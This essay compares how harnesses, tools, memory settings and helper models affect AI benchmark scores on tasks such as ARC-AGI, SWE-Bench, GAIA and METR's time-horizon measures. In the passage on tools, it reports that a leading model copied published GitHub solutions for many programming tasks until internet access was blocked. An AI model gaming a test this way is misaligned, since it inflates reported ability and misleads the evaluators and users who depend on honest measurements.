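A network that never put its reasoning into words would have little to write down. It could save its activations, but these take up far more space than notes, and any later change to the weights might make them unusable. Its developers would then have to solve continual learning or have the network write notes. Notes would be a fairly small compromise, since people use them too, but the network would again rely on text for whatever it needed to remember.

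Constant learning also makes an AI system harder to test and keep aligned. Stephanie Chan points out in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many methods for doing this are designed for a model that doesn't change. Cursor deals with this by testing each new version before release, which works for a model that changes every few hours.

*Position* (2026) recommends a compromise in which new experience goes first into the context, then into a long-term store, and only occasionally into the weights. That seems the most practical plan for either kind of system, because the model can use new facts immediately while its developers check what should become permanent. It would also let a unified network run continuously without learning continuously. Sutton would object that such a system still can't form new abstractions as it works. To settle this, someone would have to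 give two copies of a model the same job for several months, one with frozen weights and good notes and the other with weights that keep changing. Comparisons so far have covered only single documents, short lists of facts and invented news.

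## How far do models get with tools, harnesses and helper models?

Today's strongest AI systems combine frozen weights with good notes. Most also use tools, and some call other models, so these systems are the main evidence that a modular system could reach superhuman AI first. But a score for the whole system doesn't show how much the model itself contributed.

### Why leave work outside the network?

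A small agent called The Duck shows how the loop works. It won first place in a mid-competition prize from ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind the ARC-AGI tests. The competition used ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple video games without instructions. Its harness turns the game's current state into Python variables. A small language model reasons about them and writes code, the harness runs the code and returns the output, and the model chooses a move. The game then changes and the cycle repeats.

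*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reviews the research behind such loops. ReAct alternates written reasoning with tool calls, and Toolformer trains a model to decide when to call a tool. In program-aided language models (PAL), the model translates a problem into code, and an interpreter runs the code to do the exact calculation.

Multiplying two 20-digit numbers shows why running code helps. Long multiplication takes 20 × 20 = 400 single-digit products and roughly as many additions. If a model writes each of these 800 steps correctly 99.9% of the time, it gets the answer right only 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 45% of the time. With code, it writes one line containing the two numbers' 40 digits, then copies out a product of at most 40 digits. At the same error rate per digit, it gets all 80 digits right 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 92% of the time.

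Multiplying with code also takes far less computation than having the model write out the steps. A model that uses 12 billion parameters per token does about 24 billion arithmetic operations to write each token, so 800 steps of one token each would take about 19 trillion. An ordinary processor needs only a handful of operations to do the same multiplication. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theorems about depth don't rule out a network that multiplies exactly in its activations, but it would use far more computation than a calculator.

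Search is useful because frozen weights can't contain this morning's share prices. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, whereas a network that checks its own proof may make the same mistake twice. By Simon's rule, separating all these jobs from the model should do little harm. But a tool's result still depends on the model's request. If the model translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, it can produce a valid proof of a different statement.

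### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses with the same model. The score depends on how many actions the model needs to finish each level compared with a human baseline. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the formula squares that ratio, so an AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs on games that ARC Prize doesn't publish:

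| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

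The harnesses differ in what they preserve between requests. The Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike, keeps only the notes Astra writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps Astra's private reasoning, and it compacts the history when a game runs long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

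An earlier OpenAI experiment helps explain why memory matters so much. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol playing in the official harness of the time. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

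The adapter did not solve the games for Astra, since it contained no strategies for them and the same weights chose every move. Both results measure how well the network plays with a particular memory setup, rather than the network alone. The Standard setup restricts Astra's memory, while the adapter lets it remember in the way OpenAI trained its models to.

This result is evidence both for and against the single-network view. Astra improved when it could build on more of its earlier thinking, which is roughly what people who want an unbroken internal state would predict. But ordinary software preserved and compacted that thinking, and OpenAI describes what its harness retains as reasoning messages, not hidden states.

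The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its hand-made harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet therefore rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

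General harnesses can still make a large difference. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The company was testing its own product, so the result needs independent confirmation. Karten's *Continual Harness* compared two harnesses that update an agent's skills as it plays. With the same model, one scored 20.54% on the public games for $774 and the other scored 8.25% for $5,674.

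ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it run code but supplied no specialised tools. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote its own program to find routes, then added rules for combat, a model of the moving patrols and a program that compared its predictions with what happened.

### Do models absorb their scaffolding?

Kilpatrick's prediction that models will absorb their harnesses could come true in two ways. Training could teach the model a skill that the harness used to supply. The Decoder gives the example of chain of thought, which began as a prompting technique and was later built into models. Or the developer could run the harness on its own servers, where customers no longer see it. Only the first makes the system more unified, and outsiders often can't tell from the results which has happened.

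In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Land, an independent researcher, built a system around GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 that generates up to 29 candidate answers, some by reasoning in text, some from images and some by writing code. Three runs of a judge model then compare the reasoning behind all the candidates. Each run gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. The rules allow two guesses, so the system submits the two answers with the most points. It scored 72.9%, at a cost of $38.99 a puzzle. On the public puzzles, the system solved seven more with the judges than it would have with a majority vote.

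In the same month, February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Deep Think scored 84.6%, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*. That is higher than Land's system scored, but Deep Think may also be partly an assembly rather than a single model. The previous version explored several hypotheses in parallel and ran code to reach its 45.1%, according to Doshi (2025) in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*. If the new version works similarly, Google's product includes some of what Land built outside the models.

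Claude Opus gives better evidence of absorption. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Opus 4.5's 37.6% as the best verified result for a commercial model. Google DeepMind's table lists Opus 4.6 at 68.8%, so a single newer model came within about four points of Land's system of older models. Even specialists can confuse a model's score with that of a system built on it. Land's paper lists 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro as a standalone model, but Google's own table lists 31.1%. The higher figure matches the score of a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro.

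In one year, Google DeepMind went from a modular system for mathematics to something that looked much more like a single model. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people first translated the problems into the formal language Lean. AlphaProof searched for formal proofs, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. One of the solutions took three days. In 2025, an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the contest's four and a half hours. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold.

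The Lean translation, the separate geometry system and the long search had all become unnecessary for that level of performance. This is probably the strongest case for absorption, though several things complicate it. The two contests used different problems, the language models had improved, and Deep Think again explored many lines of reasoning in parallel. Google had also given it a collection of good solutions and general hints on how to approach olympiad problems. The 2025 proofs needed human graders, whereas Lean could check those from 2024, so people may still need a proof checker to trust a proof even if a model no longer needs one to find it.

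FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, gives a much weaker comparison. Google's AI co-mathematician, an agent system, scored 48% in May 2026, and Astra scored 97.6% in September (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98%). Between those two results, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published a corrected version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A faulty answer key may have lowered the earlier system's score. Astra was also a newer and stronger model. Epoch AI normally lets models run Python on these problems, so Astra's score isn't that of a network working alone either.

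The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) covers more models and harnesses, using published scores on a standard set of software engineering tasks. Scores with Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness, while those with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. With Opus 4.5, a harness of about 100 lines of code scored 76.8%, almost as much as a far more elaborate one.

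Gaps tend to shrink as scores approach the maximum, but that doesn't fully explain the change. For the older model, the odds of solving a task were about 2.3 times as high in the best harness as in the worst, compared with about 1.3 times for the newer ones. However, the survey pools two Opus models and covers fewer harnesses for them than for Sonnet, which would also narrow the range.

### Routers and teams of models

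OpenAI moved towards more parts in August 2025, when GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each request. Routing mainly saves money. If the fast model costs a tenth as much as the slow one and can handle 80% of requests, the average cost falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 28% of sending everything to the slow one. But the router also failed for part of its first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. OpenAI's launch announcement described a plan to merge the two models' abilities into a single model, so the router is better evidence that computation is expensive than that intelligence requires separate models.

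Teams of agents could help more directly, by trying several approaches or checking one another's work. Land's system seems to have benefited from both. But extra agents don't help everywhere. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on CORE-Bench v1.1, where the task is to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% without helper agents. When it could run up to one, three, six or nine at once, it scored 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4% respectively. With 39 tasks, the scores differ by at most two tasks, and the score without helpers left little room for improvement.

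*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used harder questions, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning and so left more room for scores to differ. It compared three harnesses. The first ran a simple loop, the second wrote a plan before acting, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. On the harder of two difficulty levels, the third harness beat the simple loop with Anthropic's Claude models but not with Google's or OpenAI's. The results contradicted Starace's preregistered prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by as much as 28 points.

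That finding goes against absorption, but the experiment has some weaknesses. Starace switched off the models' reasoning modes to save money, which may have left more for the harness to do. The simple loop had different web tools from the other two. The 28-point gap leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs are counted as failures.

### The same model in different harnesses

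Other experiments that hold the model fixed have produced very different results for how much the harness matters. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) tested three open models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. One harness gave the model only a command line, while the others added tools for reading, searching and editing files. Two of the models did almost equally well in all three harnesses.

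*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a larger effect in simulated customer-service conversations, though with only 15 tasks per combination. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects examples from other sources, including one in which automatic revision improved a harness for command-line tasks.

| Source | Task | Model | Lowest to highest score | Gap in points |
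|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | Programming | Kimi K3 | 96.0% to 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Dan and colleagues | Programming | Inkling | 84.1% to 91.6% | 7.5 |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Command line | GPT-5.4 | 69.7% to 77.0% | 7.3 |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Reproducing papers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.1% to 100% | 17.9 |
| Nadgir and colleagues | Reproducing papers | GPT-5.4 | 51.3% to 94.9% | 43.6 |
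| *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* | Customer service | GPT-4o | Only the gap | 26.7 |

Dan and colleagues calculate that the choice of harness explains 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeds. Even the choice between the three models explains only 2.7%. Most of the variation comes from the difficulty of the task and from chance. The harness had a clearer effect on the number of tokens used. Kimi K3 used twice as many per solved task in one harness as in another.

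The largest gaps seem to come from a poor match between a model and a harness. In Nadgir and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in the same harness in which Opus 4.6 scored 100%. So no harness was best for every model, and a model could look weak because it was tested in a harness that suited a competitor. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's model keeps its abilities across harnesses, but this is the developer's own claim.

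Changing the harness can change which model appears best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how consistently different harnesses rank the same models, with a value near zero meaning almost no agreement. The estimate was 0.852 on the original CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on a test of web browsing. The web-browsing estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

Adding tools doesn't always improve a system. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* lists an agent whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% when its developers cut its tools from 15 to two. Tools can also inflate a score. Before Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, a leading model copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the programming tasks it solved. Once they blocked the site, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

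Newer rankings still don't separate a model's ability from the effect of the software around it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released after Astra, leads a general index of model ability by one point. But Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that it trails Claude Opus 5.5 at programming when Opus runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Without a test of both models in the same harness, we can't tell whether Gemini trails because of the model or the software around it.

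Models now do much of the planning and breaking down of tasks that harnesses used to do. They still depend heavily on harnesses for memory and the ability to act, and companies have a strong incentive to adapt the two to each other.

### Why text-reasoning models with tools hold the records

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the system's successes and failures, which can be written as

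p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, p is the system's chance of success, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.86. The system would then succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 2.4 hours.

METR's time horizon estimates rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks aren't long enough. All these models reason in text, and METR runs them in harnesses with tools. As Starace notes, METR treats its horizons as lower bounds because a better harness might raise them. METR spent two to three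 weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two of the models it tested and less on the others.

These records are strong evidence that the combination works, but only weak evidence against other designs, because no one has entered a serious competitor. The best results for reasoning without text come from a model with 3 billion parameters, while companies have spent billions of dollars on models that reason in text. The tests also favor models that reason in text. Most tasks are given as written instructions, and the system works through a command line or a web browser, so a network that can perceive a room and respond within a fifth of a second has little chance to use those abilities.

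Besides the abundance of text to train on, companies had practical reasons to develop this combination first. Programs and mathematical answers are easy to check automatically, so companies could use reinforcement learning on a large scale. Adding an existing tool costs almost nothing, and customers can install an agent that works with the files and software they already have. The records therefore partly reflect what was cheapest to build and sell.

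Models' success with tools doesn't show that they have to reason in text. A network could think entirely in its activations and write only when it needs to run a program or search the web, much as a person can think without words and then type a query. It would still benefit from exact calculation, current information and a proof checker. No one has yet given a large network that reasons this way the same tools and amount of training as the record-holding models.
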